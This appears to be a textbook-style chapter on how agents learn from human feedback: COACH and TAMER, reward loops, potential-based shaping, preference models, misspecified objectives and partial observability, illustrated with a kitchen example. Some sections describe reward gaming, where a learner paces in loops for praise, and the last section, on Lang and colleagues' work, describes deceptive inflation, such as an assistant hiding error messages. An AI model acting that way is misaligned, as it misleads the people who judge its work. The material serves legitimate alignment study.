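θ stands for the policy's parameters, and ∇ log π is the direction in which changing them makes the action more likely. Praise raises the action's probability, blame lowers it, and silence leaves it alone. Suppose θ is the logarithm of the odds on adding an onion, and α = 1. At 20%, praise of 0.8 raises the probability to about 32%. At 90%, praise of 0.1 raises it only to 90.1%. The praise is weaker, but it still strengthens the habit.

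If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected reward and converge to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves. Feedback equal to the full value Q also works, because Q differs from the advantage only by a number that is the same for every action, and subtracting that number doesn't change the average update. Ana doesn't need to give fractional scores like 0.8 either. She could say "good", worth 1, after 80% of Ben's onions when he is starting out and after 10% when he is nearly reliable.

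In practice, COACH also keeps a fading record of recent actions, so one "good" can reward a whole sequence. Ana can't see Ben's policy, so she has to estimate it from his behaviour.

### Whether people praise improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on the learner's policy by asking online participants to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers first told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. A bad dog walked through the green squares, an alright dog took a longer route around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

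Each person trained the dog for three episodes. The dog behaved according to its description in the first two, then took the "alright" route in the third regardless of the feedback it had received. The researchers compared the ratings of the first step in the third episode, which was the same for everyone.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (so the dog improved) | 9.8 | 24 |
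| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (so the dog got worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Ratings for improving dogs differed significantly from those for each of the other groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

This is good evidence that feedback doesn't depend on the action alone. It is weaker evidence that feedback reflects the advantage. For a dog that always takes the alright route, taking it again has an advantage of zero, but participants punished that dog, and slightly more than the dog that got worse. They may have been comparing the dog's route with the best route as well as with the dog's past behavior. They may also have been lenient toward a dog they had been told was bad.

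Earlier studies found that trainers give less praise as the learner improves. This would happen if their feedback reflected the advantage, but also if they were getting tired. Fatigue is a less likely explanation for the results of the dog experiment, because everyone rated the same step at the same point.

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot to perform five behaviours, such as following a ball. They report that COACH learned each one in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn the two built from smaller parts, and tended to forget what it had learned.

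The researchers deliberately reproduced the forgetting. A trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to move toward a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. To see why, suppose TAMER predicted feedback of 8 for staying and 5 for moving. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single reward of 1 would lower the prediction for staying to 4.5, below the prediction for moving.

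The trainer in the robot study was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used the diminishing praise that COACH was designed for, so the comparison doesn't show how the two algorithms would perform with an ordinary user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks. Its agent learned tasks in Minecraft from screen images and 10–15 minutes of live feedback.

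People also differ in how they train. According to Zhang and colleagues, some mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some mainly punish, and others give little feedback. Ana's silence therefore suggests that Ben did something wrong if she belongs to the first group, and that he did something right if she belongs to the second. Researchers have also changed what trainers mean by silence by telling them how the agent would interpret it. A learner that always treats silence as neutral would miss this information.

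### When a learner with the wrong interpretation still succeeds

If Ben can't be sure what Ana means, he could use an algorithm that works for several kinds of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, designed a variant of COACH for this purpose, called E-COACH. At each step *t* of an episode, it updates

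e ← e + ∇ log π(a | s) and θ ← θ + α·γ^t·f·e.

The record *e* contains every action since the start of the episode, so each piece of feedback affects all the actions that led up to it. Shah and colleagues analyse three kinds of feedback:

- *One-step reward.* Every action receives credit for the discounted rewards that follow it. Their sum is an estimate of the action's value, so the updates follow the usual gradient.
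- *Labels.* Ana gives 1 if Ben does what she would have done and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, an endless run of correct actions is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and any mistake lowers the total. The policy that earns the most labels is therefore the one she has in mind.
- *Advantage.* Later feedback averages out to zero. If Ben adds an onion 20% of the time, his average advantage is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0. Only the feedback for the current action remains, as in COACH.

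When Ana's feedback is reward or advantage, the proof guarantees that E-COACH converges to a local optimum or to a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but some changes would still improve the policy. When her feedback is labels, the proof assumes that E-COACH finds a nearly optimal policy for earning them. In all three cases, Ana must give consistent feedback at every step.

The argument about labels also depends on the run never ending. Suppose Ben is one step from serving the soup, and Ana's feedback stops when he serves it. Serving earns him one label, worth 1. If he instead steps away and back forever, as in the onion loop, he earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, worth about 4.7. Ana can prevent this here by giving −1 for a wrong step instead of 0.

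According to Shah and colleagues, the original COACH can go wrong because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, going left earns 4 points and then 10 more, while going right earns 10 immediately. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH compares the undiscounted totals, 14 and 10, and goes left. They make the same criticism of COACH with labels, but it is less convincing there because matching Ana at every step earns the most labels with or without discounting.

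They then compared E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER on a 10×10 grid with simulated feedback, running each learner ten times for 150 episodes.

| Learner | One-step reward | Labels | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Q-learning | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| TAMER | Did poorly | Succeeded | Had difficulty |

Q-learning did well with advantage feedback even though it isn't designed for a signal that changes with the policy, but there is no proof that it always will. It is also unsettled whether TAMER has difficulty with advantage feedback, since Shah and colleagues note that MacGlashan and colleagues found that it did well. If TAMER could track the changing feedback, its greedy choice would be correct, because the best action always has the highest advantage.

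These results show that an algorithm can sometimes work even when it misinterprets feedback. But the grid was small, and the simulated trainer stuck to one kind of feedback. A person who switches between praising improvement and labeling mistakes satisfies none of the three assumptions.

### Comparing two attempts

Ana could instead watch two short clips of Ben at work and say which she prefers. Ben then has to decide what she compared. The usual assumption is that she compared the total reward in each clip:

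P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the totals. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and whole clips in place of single actions. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2017 system that used it to learn a reward function from clips one to two seconds long, with feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

Ana may instead compare *regret*, the reward Ben lost by not acting as well as possible. Suppose Ben loses 1 point per step and earns 20 for serving soup, which ends the task. In clip 1, he is far from the pot and takes five steps straight toward it. In clip 2, he is holding finished soup one step from the counter but wastes four steps before serving it.

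| | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1: walks straight to the pot | −5 | 0 |
| Clip 2: dithers, then serves | 15 | 4 |

If Ana compares total reward, she will almost certainly prefer clip 2, because the total includes the advantage Ben gets from starting near the counter. If she compares regret, she will prefer clip 1 about 98% of the time (using the same formula with negative regret in place of total reward), because regret measures only how well Ben acted from where he started.

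Regret resembles the advantage, except that it compares Ben's behavior with the best possible policy instead of his current one. Regret could explain why people punished the dog that always took the alright route, but not why they rewarded the dog that had just improved. Knox and other colleagues have since argued that regret describes people's comparisons better than total reward does. But judging by regret is harder for Ana, because she has to know what Ben could have done.

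If she compares behaviours by regret and Ben assumes she compares them by total reward, he may learn a reward function that gives 0 for every best action and a negative number for any other. This does no harm while the kitchen stays the same, because the learned function is a shaped version of the true reward and leads to the same best policy. But if someone moves the pot to the opposite wall, the learned function still penalises him for walking away from where the pot used to be.

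Whichever quantity Ana compares, her choices between clips of equal length also can't rule out a reward that adds 2 points to every step, because the addition changes both totals equally. Ben loses 1 point for each step he stands still under the true reward, but the extra 2 points would turn that loss into a gain of 1. If the task ends when he serves the soup, he would then do best never to serve it.

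## Shaping human feedback so that an agent learns faster

Ben is less likely to misread Ana if she adapts her feedback to the way he learns. She can choose what to praise, when and how much, and a designer can build an interface that helps her. Good feedback should teach Ben from fewer examples, but learning speed alone is a poor test of feedback. If he falls into a loop like the one with the onion, he will quickly earn more praise per minute without ever delivering the soup. Researchers therefore need to score a learner on the real task, using a measure that was not used in its training.

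### Praise for progress

Suppose Ana gives Ben 1 point of praise for every step toward the pot and nothing for a step away. Ben starts three steps from the pot, and later rewards count in full (γ = 1). If he walks straight there, he earns 3 points. If he alternates between stepping forward and back for 100 steps, he earns 50 points without reaching the pot.

Ana can close this loop by taking away a point for each step back. Ng, Harada and Russell generalised the idea in 1999 as *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from s to s′ earns an extra

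F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is the same reward shaping that hides a partner's true reward from an observer, with Φ in place of −g. Let the potential Φ be minus the number of steps to the pot. With γ = 1, Ben earns −2 + 3 = 1 for moving from three steps away to two, and −3 + 2 = −1 for moving back. His shaping rewards over any loop add up to zero, because he ends with the potential he started with.

With γ = 0.9, the step forward earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 and the step back earns −0.7, so a single trip forward and back leaves him slightly ahead. He still has no reason to keep doing it:

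- Stepping forward and back forever earns (1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.81) = 3.
- Walking straight to the pot earns 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3.

The discounted sum of F from a state s is −Φ(s), whatever Ben does, as long as the potential is zero where the task ends. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in s by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Shaping can still speed up learning because the extra reward arrives immediately. In the ideal case, Φ(s) is the value of the best policy from s. The real reward plus F then averages zero for a best action and less than zero for any other, so Ben only has to look one step ahead.

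Ordinary human feedback breaks most of the conditions behind this guarantee:

- A step back must cost what the step forward earned. Ana may not bother to punish it.
- The potential must stay fixed. Ana may praise a step less once Ben has mastered it. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between how fast a shaping signal changes and how stable the learner remains as unresolved.
- The extra reward must depend only on the states before and after the move. Ana may praise Ben for the way he did something, even if another way would have had the same result.
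- There must be a real reward as well. Since F gives every route the same total, it can't tell a reward-maximising Ben where to go if it is all he has.

The last condition matters most when Ben doesn't know the objective. Potential-based shaping can help him reach a goal that another reward already defines, but he can't learn what the goal is from it unless he treats the feedback as something other than a reward.

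### Rewards and punishments as messages

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used reward loops to test what people intend when they reward and punish. A teacher who expects the learner to maximise rewards should avoid creating loops, but one who uses rewards and punishments to say "right" and "wrong" has no reason to.

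In their task, a virtual dog had to follow a path around two sides of a 3×3 grid to a house, without entering the four garden squares. Each of 39 participants saw 24 different dogs take one step, which covered all the possible moves. They responded to each step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to treats, which the researchers scored from −1 to 1.

Feedback from 36 of the 39 participants contained at least one loop that a reward-maximising dog could exploit. In the largest, the dog walked most of the way along the path and returned to the start through the garden. This six-step trip earned an average of 1.20. A participant who scolded the two steps into and through the garden and praised the other four would create such a loop. Yet 35 participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback.

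Two patterns of feedback were common. Fifteen people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded any step onto a path square, even when the dog was walking away from the house, so the dog could earn treats by pacing up and down the path. A learner that took each reward to mean the action was correct would learn the task from the first group but not reliably from the second. Ho and colleagues suggest that the second group may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route.

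The loops didn't depend on whether the feedback was physical or verbal. In a repeat of the experiment with 80 people, half used a scale with only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and half used one with only scolding and praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

One objection is that these people may have meant the rewards as incentives but failed to foresee the loops. In a further experiment, 37 people were shown a loop while training a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it gradually improved, performed perfectly for two days, and then walked the large loop on the last day. People still gave the loop an average total of 0.67. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier account of the same data by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), reports that 24 of the 37 gave it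 a positive total.

This only partly answers the objection, because the dog walked the loop just once. But Ho and colleagues also had people train algorithms that did respond to their feedback, and report a strong bias toward communication across all their experiments. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, similarly found that people expected harmless punishments that carried a message to work as well as harmful ones.

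If people mean their feedback as messages, designing a safe system of incentives doesn't come naturally to them. Other methods can get more from their feedback, but while some make Ana's objective clearer, others change what she says to suit the algorithm.

### Choosing what to ask

Ben can learn faster by choosing which pairs of clips Ana compares. If eight recipes are equally likely, he should look for a pair where four recipes predict one answer and four predict the other. A reliable answer then halves the list, which gives him one bit of information, and three such answers identify the recipe. If all eight recipes predict the same answer, he learns nothing by asking.

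She also has to be able to answer the question. If the two clips look so similar that she picks the wrong one 20% of the time, a question that splits the eight recipes evenly gives Ben only 0.28 bits. A question that separates one recipe from the other seven gives him 0.35 bits if she answers it correctly 95% of the time, so he should ask that one.

The type of question matters too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) analyses how different types of feedback narrow the set of possible rewards when the amount of feedback is tightly limited and when it is unlimited. The unlimited case isolates what a type of feedback can reveal in principle. For example, Ben can learn whether standing still earns or loses him points from clips of different lengths, but not from clips of equal length. He can ask Ana to compare standing still for two steps with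 standing still for six. If she judges by total reward, she will prefer the shorter clip when standing still loses points and the longer one when it earns them.

Better questions have saved real users time. People answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got closer matches with the trained image assistant from M R and colleagues than with the untrained version. The evidence for demonstrations is weaker because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their instructive paths only with a simulated human.

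Ben can clarify Ana's objective by choosing his questions well, without needing her to answer any differently. But this depends on his model of how she answers. If she judges clips by regret and he assumes she judges them by total reward, well-chosen questions may only lead him to the wrong reward function sooner.

### Showing what the learner knows and what it should have done

Ana could also give better feedback if she knew what Ben had already learned. In the eight-day experiment, people's ratings of the dog's ability correlated at 0.95 on average with its true ability, but their ratings of its day-to-day improvement correlated at only 0.44. If people find improvement hard to judge on nine squares, they will probably need help judging it in a robot that has learned hundreds of habits.

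*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) describes a system that teaches a person an agent's reward function. It keeps an estimate of what the person believes, shows demonstrations, and then tests the person on situations that look different from the demonstrations. After a wrong answer, it explains the mistake and gives more tests until the person understands. In the kitchen, such a system might show Ana that Ben's reward function doesn't penalize bumping into people, so she knows what to correct. Her better understanding would speed up Ben's learning only if she then gave better feedback.

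In *counterfactual feedback*, the person (Ana) criticizes what the learner (Ben) did and also tells him what would have been better. If Ben had five possible moves and no idea which was right, "no" would leave him with four, while "no, you should have fetched a bowl" would leave him with one.

Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, added two forms of counterfactual feedback to TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict a trainer's feedback. The trainer can name a better action for the same situation (a *counterfactual action*) or a situation where the action would have been right (a *counterfactual state*), such as "adding an onion would be good if the pot weren't full". The learner labels the criticised case −1 and the suggested case +1. An additional training term pushes the network's internal representations of the two cases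 apart, so that the network learns what distinguishes them.

Karalus and Lindner tested the method on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid. The trainer was a program that had already learned the task, and the results combined 25 random starts. They scored the learners on the tasks' own rewards, which the learners never saw. Counterfactual actions and counterfactual states both sped up learning overall, mostly early in training, and the actions helped more. Random correct examples helped less than counterfactuals, so extra data alone didn't explain the gain. When the trainer sometimes gave random feedback, agents using counterfactual actions still beat ordinary TAMER, but those using counterfactual states struggled to match it.

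These results don't show that a person could train an agent in less time, because the researchers counted steps in the task, not the effort of thinking up alternatives, and the trainer always had a competent policy to consult. Ben learns more about what Ana wants from a counterfactual, but giving one is harder for her. Like the sports coach in an example from Zhang and colleagues, she may recognise a bad move without knowing which move would have been better.

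### Training people to fit the learner's model

A designer can instead try to make people's answers fit the learner's assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. The researchers tried to get people to judge the clips by total reward or by regret, the reward lost by not acting as well as possible. In some tests they used *change in expected return*, which adds the reward earned during a clip to the improvement in the vehicle's prospects. This ranks clips the same way as regret when there are no chance events, but the two can differ when there are. For example, a foolish gamble that pays off does badly on regret because it was a bad decision, but does well on change in expected return because it left the vehicle better off.

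Participants learned the true reward function before comparing any clips, so the researchers could check whether participants' answers followed the intended rule. The learning algorithm received only the answers. The last column of the table shows whether reward functions learned from these answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from an untreated group's answers.

| Intervention | Intended rule | People per group | Closer to the rule? | Learned reward |
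|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each clip | Total reward | 39 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes | Better |
| Train people in the same task | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Train people, then change the task | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 10 | No clear difference | Better |
| Change the question | Total reward | 9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
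| | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Better |
| Change the question, with chance events | Change in expected return | 10 | Not significantly | Better |
| | Regret | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing people the numbers was a proof of concept, since a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Training people and rewording the question are practical, and rewording takes little effort. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by total reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements by regret. Small changes in wording can have unexpected effects. A question meant to encourage judgements by change in expected return significantly shifted people toward regret instead.

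The gains in the last column are less certain than the changes in people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the gains from graphs, without a statistical test, and most groups had only nine or ten people. They conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their results table lists one case as worse.

In that case, people trained to judge by total reward followed the rule much more closely than the untreated group, yet the algorithm learned less from them. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what an algorithm can identify from comparisons of total reward. Answers that fit the learner's model may not be informative, so a designer who checked only the fit would have mistaken this training for a success.

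Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to change how people turn what they want into answers, without changing what they want. In the kitchen, Ana might naturally prefer the clip in which Ben walks straight to the pot over the one in which he dithers and then serves the soup. If Ben asks about immediate outcomes, she should choose the second clip. Her objective is the same in both cases, and Ben can interpret both answers correctly as long as he knows which question she was answering.

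Each question leaves something out, however. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where total reward shows that winning is better than losing, while regret shows that buying a ticket is still a mistake. They suggest collecting both kinds of answer, which would give a learner more information than training everyone to give only one.

It may also be easier to change the algorithm than the people. In the experiment that changed the task, untrained people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted total reward. People trained to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the training didn't bring their answers any closer to regret in the new task. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) raises the concern that when people and machines interact successfully, it is often because the people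 have adapted, which unfairly disadvantages those with less experience of technology.

People may also change their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. So a designer who wants to know Ana's own preferences has to consider what she thinks Ben will do with her answers.

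### Giving less feedback as the learner improves

Teachers often adjust their feedback as a learner improves. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one person teaching the other by text message. Teachers tended to start by describing what was good or bad, then switched to praise and criticism as the learner's score rose. About 63% of the games included praise or criticism and 34% included descriptions, but only 6% included instructions. Describing what matters is easier than dictating the best route, and the learner can reuse the description in a new situation.

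Teachers may also give less praise once the learner is doing well. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this saves effort and removes the need for a separate training phase. Less praise can also make a loop less rewarding. When Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before walking the large loop, the loop's average total was 0.19, no longer clearly above zero. But people still rewarded the correct steps along the path, so smaller loops may have remained.

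Whether less praise is enough depends on what other rewards Ben can earn. Suppose he is one step from the counter with finished soup, worth 20 points when served. With γ = 0.9 and praise of 6 for each step toward the counter, serving earns 26 points, while stepping away and back forever earns about 28. If Ana halves her praise, serving earns 23 and the loop earns about 14, so he serves the soup. But if praise is his only reward, reducing it shrinks both totals by the same proportion, so the loop still earns more.

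None of these studies measured whether tapering makes an agent learn faster. The dogs followed a script, and MacGlashan and colleagues' robot trials didn't isolate the effect of reducing praise. Ana can taper her praise without expressing herself unnaturally, but tapering changes what her silence means. Silence may mean early in training that Ben did something wrong, and later that he no longer needs to be told he is right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that take the trainer's strategy into account, including the use of silence. If Ben always treats silence as approval, Ana has to keep correcting him until he is reliable, because he will take her silence about a mistake as permission to repeat it.

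## When the objective or the evidence for it is only partly visible

Ben can misunderstand what Ana wants even if her feedback is clear and he interprets it as she intends. The recipe she has in mind may not be on his list. She may not know yet which dish she prefers, or she may change her mind halfway through. One of them may not see something important, such as the mess Ben has left in the kitchen. More data can solve only some of these problems.

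| Problem | Example | Can more data solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The true objective isn't among the learner's candidates | Ana is making toast, but Ben considers only soup and salad | No, but it can reveal that something is wrong |
| The person doesn't know her own preferences yet | Ana has never tried either dish | Only if she gets to try them |
| The objective changes during the task | Ana starts on soup, then decides on salad | Recent data help, but old data mislead |
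| Someone can't see part of the world | Ana sees the soup but not the kitchen | Only if it includes views that tell the possibilities apart |

### Objectives the learner has not considered

Suppose Ana is making toast. The bread is near the pot and the toaster is near the chopping board, so she walks back and forth between them. Of her first ten steps, six are toward the pot and four toward the board. Ben considers only soup and salad and assumes β = 2. The steps toward the board cancel four of those toward the pot, so his belief in soup is 0.98, the same as after two steps in the first kitchen example.

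Ben is confident because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. Soup is a poor explanation of what he saw, since a cook making soup with β = 2 would take six or fewer of ten steps toward the pot only about 2% of the time. But salad is an even worse explanation, and the probabilities he assigns to the two must add up to one. If Ana keeps walking back and forth in the same proportion, more data will make Ben even more certain of soup.

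He can detect the problem by treating β as unknown. Suppose he starts by giving equal probability to β = 2 and β = 0, where β = 0 means that her steps are random. After the same ten steps, he gives β = 0 a probability of 0.95, and his belief in soup is only 0.52. After 100 steps in the same proportion, he is practically certain that β = 0, and his belief in soup is back to 0.50. With more data, he can now see that neither recipe explains her behaviour, but he still can't learn about the toast.

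*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) develops a test of this kind for robots that people correct by hand. In its example, a robot arm is carrying a cup to a table, and a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot's reward function includes the cup's distance from the table but not its distance from people. Her push also lowers the cup a little, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

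The test compares her push *u* with *u\**, the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push. Suppose there are two, and she pushes 3 units sideways and 1 unit down. Pushing 1 unit straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11. If she had pushed only 0.3 units sideways, β̂ would be about 11. A low value suggests that she wasn't trying to change the height. The robot uses β̂ to estimate the probability that the correction concerned something it knows about, and learns less from the push when that probability is low.

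In a study by Bobu and colleagues, 12 people corrected a robot arm in four tasks. In two of the tasks, the robot's reward function lacked the feature they had to correct. In those tasks, the robot's path was significantly closer to the intended one when it used the test than when it learned from every push. In the other two, the study found no significant difference, although a study this small could have missed a modest disadvantage to using the test. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the test. But a robot that ignores a push doesn't learn what the person wanted, so it may make the same mistake again.

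Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to complete demonstrations. Their robot considered only efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. From a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, it inferred the right weights and the highest available β. From a person's less precise demonstration, it inferred the same weights with a lower β. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from someone's body, which none of the features covered, its belief was spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. A robot in that position could ask the person for clarification.

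But a low β doesn't explain what went wrong, because Ana's steps could look just as random if she were careless or kept changing her mind. The test also becomes less sensitive as the designer adds candidates, because one of them will probably fit any single demonstration fairly well. Bobu and colleagues expect that the robot would then need much more input, enough that no single candidate could explain all of it.

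### People who are still finding out what they like

In a standard assistance game, the human knows her reward function from the start. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) describes a version in which neither the human nor the robot knows it at first. The human learns about it from the rewards she receives, while the robot sees only her actions.

In one of his examples, a person drinks either tea or coffee every morning. One is worth 1 to her and the other 0, but she has to try one to find out which. Making the drink herself costs her 0.1. The robot can make a drink before she wakes up or leave the choice to her. If Ana is the person and Ben the robot, these are the average totals over 15 days, without discounting:

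| Ben's strategy | Ana already knows | Ana has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Never make a drink | 13.5 | 13.0 |
| Let her choose on day 1, then always copy that choice | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Make either drink on day 1, let her choose on day 2, then always copy that choice | 14.4 | 14.4 |

Copying Ana's first choice works best if she knows what she likes. If she doesn't, her first choice is a guess, and Ben does worse than if he had never helped. By the second day Ana knows whether she guessed right, but Ben no longer gives her a chance to show him.

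Some people also need help exploring their options. Chan simulated a person who expected so little of both drinks that she stuck with whichever she tried first. The robot learned to make her one of each before letting her choose.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) develops this into a more general model. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option in each round, and the robot chooses that option or a different one. Only the person sees the reward.

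If a person already knows the best option and makes only random mistakes, the robot can choose whatever she has suggested most often. The expected total loss then stays finite however long they play. But the same strategy can fail permanently if she always suggests the option that has worked best so far. Suppose she tries a new dish, it happens to be bad, and she goes back to an old one. If the robot also settles on the old dish, she never gets the experience that would change her mind, and the robot learns nothing more about the new dish however many suggestions she makes.

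Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this trap if the person suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot tries every option from time to time and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. It explores less and less often but never stops, and the share of poor choices falls toward zero.

People who learn better on their own aren't always easier for a robot to help. Suppose a person repeats an option if it has just produced a reward and switches if it hasn't. She does badly alone because she abandons even the best option after one unlucky result. But if every reward is either 0 or 1, the robot can always infer the last reward from her next suggestion. It therefore has the same information as if it saw the rewards itself, and the pair can do as well as the best possible learner.

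The researchers tested trained robots with simulated people in 50-round games with four options. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

| How the person learns | Robot has the right model of her | Robot assumes she knows what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
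| Picks options according to how likely each is to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans its exploration almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person knew what she wanted usually left her worse off than no help would have. The robot didn't always need an exact model of the person, though; one trained with the first kind of learner also helped the next three. The loss in the last row reflects imperfect training, since a robot could have followed that learner's suggestions. The people in these tests were all simulated, so the tests don't show which of these strategies, if any, real people use.

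### Objectives that change during the task

When Ana's choices change, she may be learning what she likes, or her preferences may have changed. If her preferences have changed but Ben treats the recipe as fixed, as in the standard assistance game, his older observations slow his learning of the new one.

He can respond faster by assuming, say, a 5% chance that Ana switches recipes before each step. His belief in soup then levels off at about 0.99, however long she walks toward the pot. If she turns round, it falls to 0.69 after one step toward the board and 0.22 after two. But he also reacts more strongly to accidental steps. If he had assumed a fixed recipe, one clumsy step after five steps toward the pot would have left his belief in soup above 0.99.

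The repeated assistance game from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drops that assumption but still rules out preference changes that the assistant causes. If Ben keeps serving soup until Ana acquires a taste for it, he has altered the preference he was supposed to satisfy, and the guarantee no longer applies. The model also doesn't cover someone whose tastes are changing while she is still discovering them.

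### Feedback from someone who sees only part of the outcome

Suppose Ana is in the dining room and can see whether Ben brings soup, but can't see the kitchen. Soup is worth 12 to her if the kitchen is clean and 2 if Ben has left a mess, while no soup is worth 0. When soup arrives, she assumes the kitchen is 80% likely to be clean, so she values the soup at 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. If Ben takes her feedback at face value, he concludes that soup is worth 10 to her with or without a mess, so he has no reason to clean up.

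Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their model, the person forms a belief about what happened and compares outcomes by their average reward under that belief. A standard algorithm that ignores this learns how good outcomes *look*. Suppose what she sees is fully determined by what happened, and the policy that looks best isn't really the best. They prove that this policy must then show at least one of two faults, compared with the best policy:

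- *Deceptive inflation* means that the person overestimates the results more. If Ben leaves a mess, Ana thinks the outcome is worth 10 when it is worth 2.
- *Overjustification* means paying a cost to make a better impression. If Ben cleans up, Ana thinks the outcome is worth 10 when it is worth 12. Suppose he spends an extra point's worth of time bringing out the clean pans to show her. The outcome is now worth 11 and looks like 11, so he gains a point in her eyes while losing one in reality.

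In one example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installing software learns to hide error messages because the user takes a log without errors as a good sign.

Ben can do better if he knows what Ana believes when she sees the soup. If C is the value of soup with a clean kitchen and M is its value with a messy one, he can infer from her feedback that 0.8C + 0.2M = 10. The true values, C = 12 and M = 2, fit this equation. But C = 10 and M = 10 also fit, which would mean she doesn't mind the mess, and so do C = 7.5 and M = 20, which would mean she likes it. Ben can't find out which values are right by asking her to judge the same view again.

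Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. When people see everything, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of each possible course of events, up to a constant. When people see only part of what happens, a learner that knows their beliefs may still be unable to rule out changes to the rewards that leave the averages under those beliefs the same. The researchers call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. In some cases it is large enough to allow arbitrarily large losses, and in others it disappears.

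In the kitchen example, the ambiguity disappears if Ana has a second kind of evidence. Suppose she sometimes hears a crash and then thinks there is only a 30% chance that the kitchen is clean. On those days she values the soup at 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5, which gives a second equation, 0.3C + 0.7M = 5. The only solution to both equations is C = 12 and M = 2.

This works only if Ben's model of her beliefs is about right. If he thinks that on quiet days she is 90% sure the kitchen is clean, he calculates values of 10.8 and 2.5, which are close enough to do little harm. If he thinks she can see the kitchen, he again treats messy soup as worth 10. In proof-of-concept experiments, Lang and colleagues found that modelling a person's limited view can improve performance.

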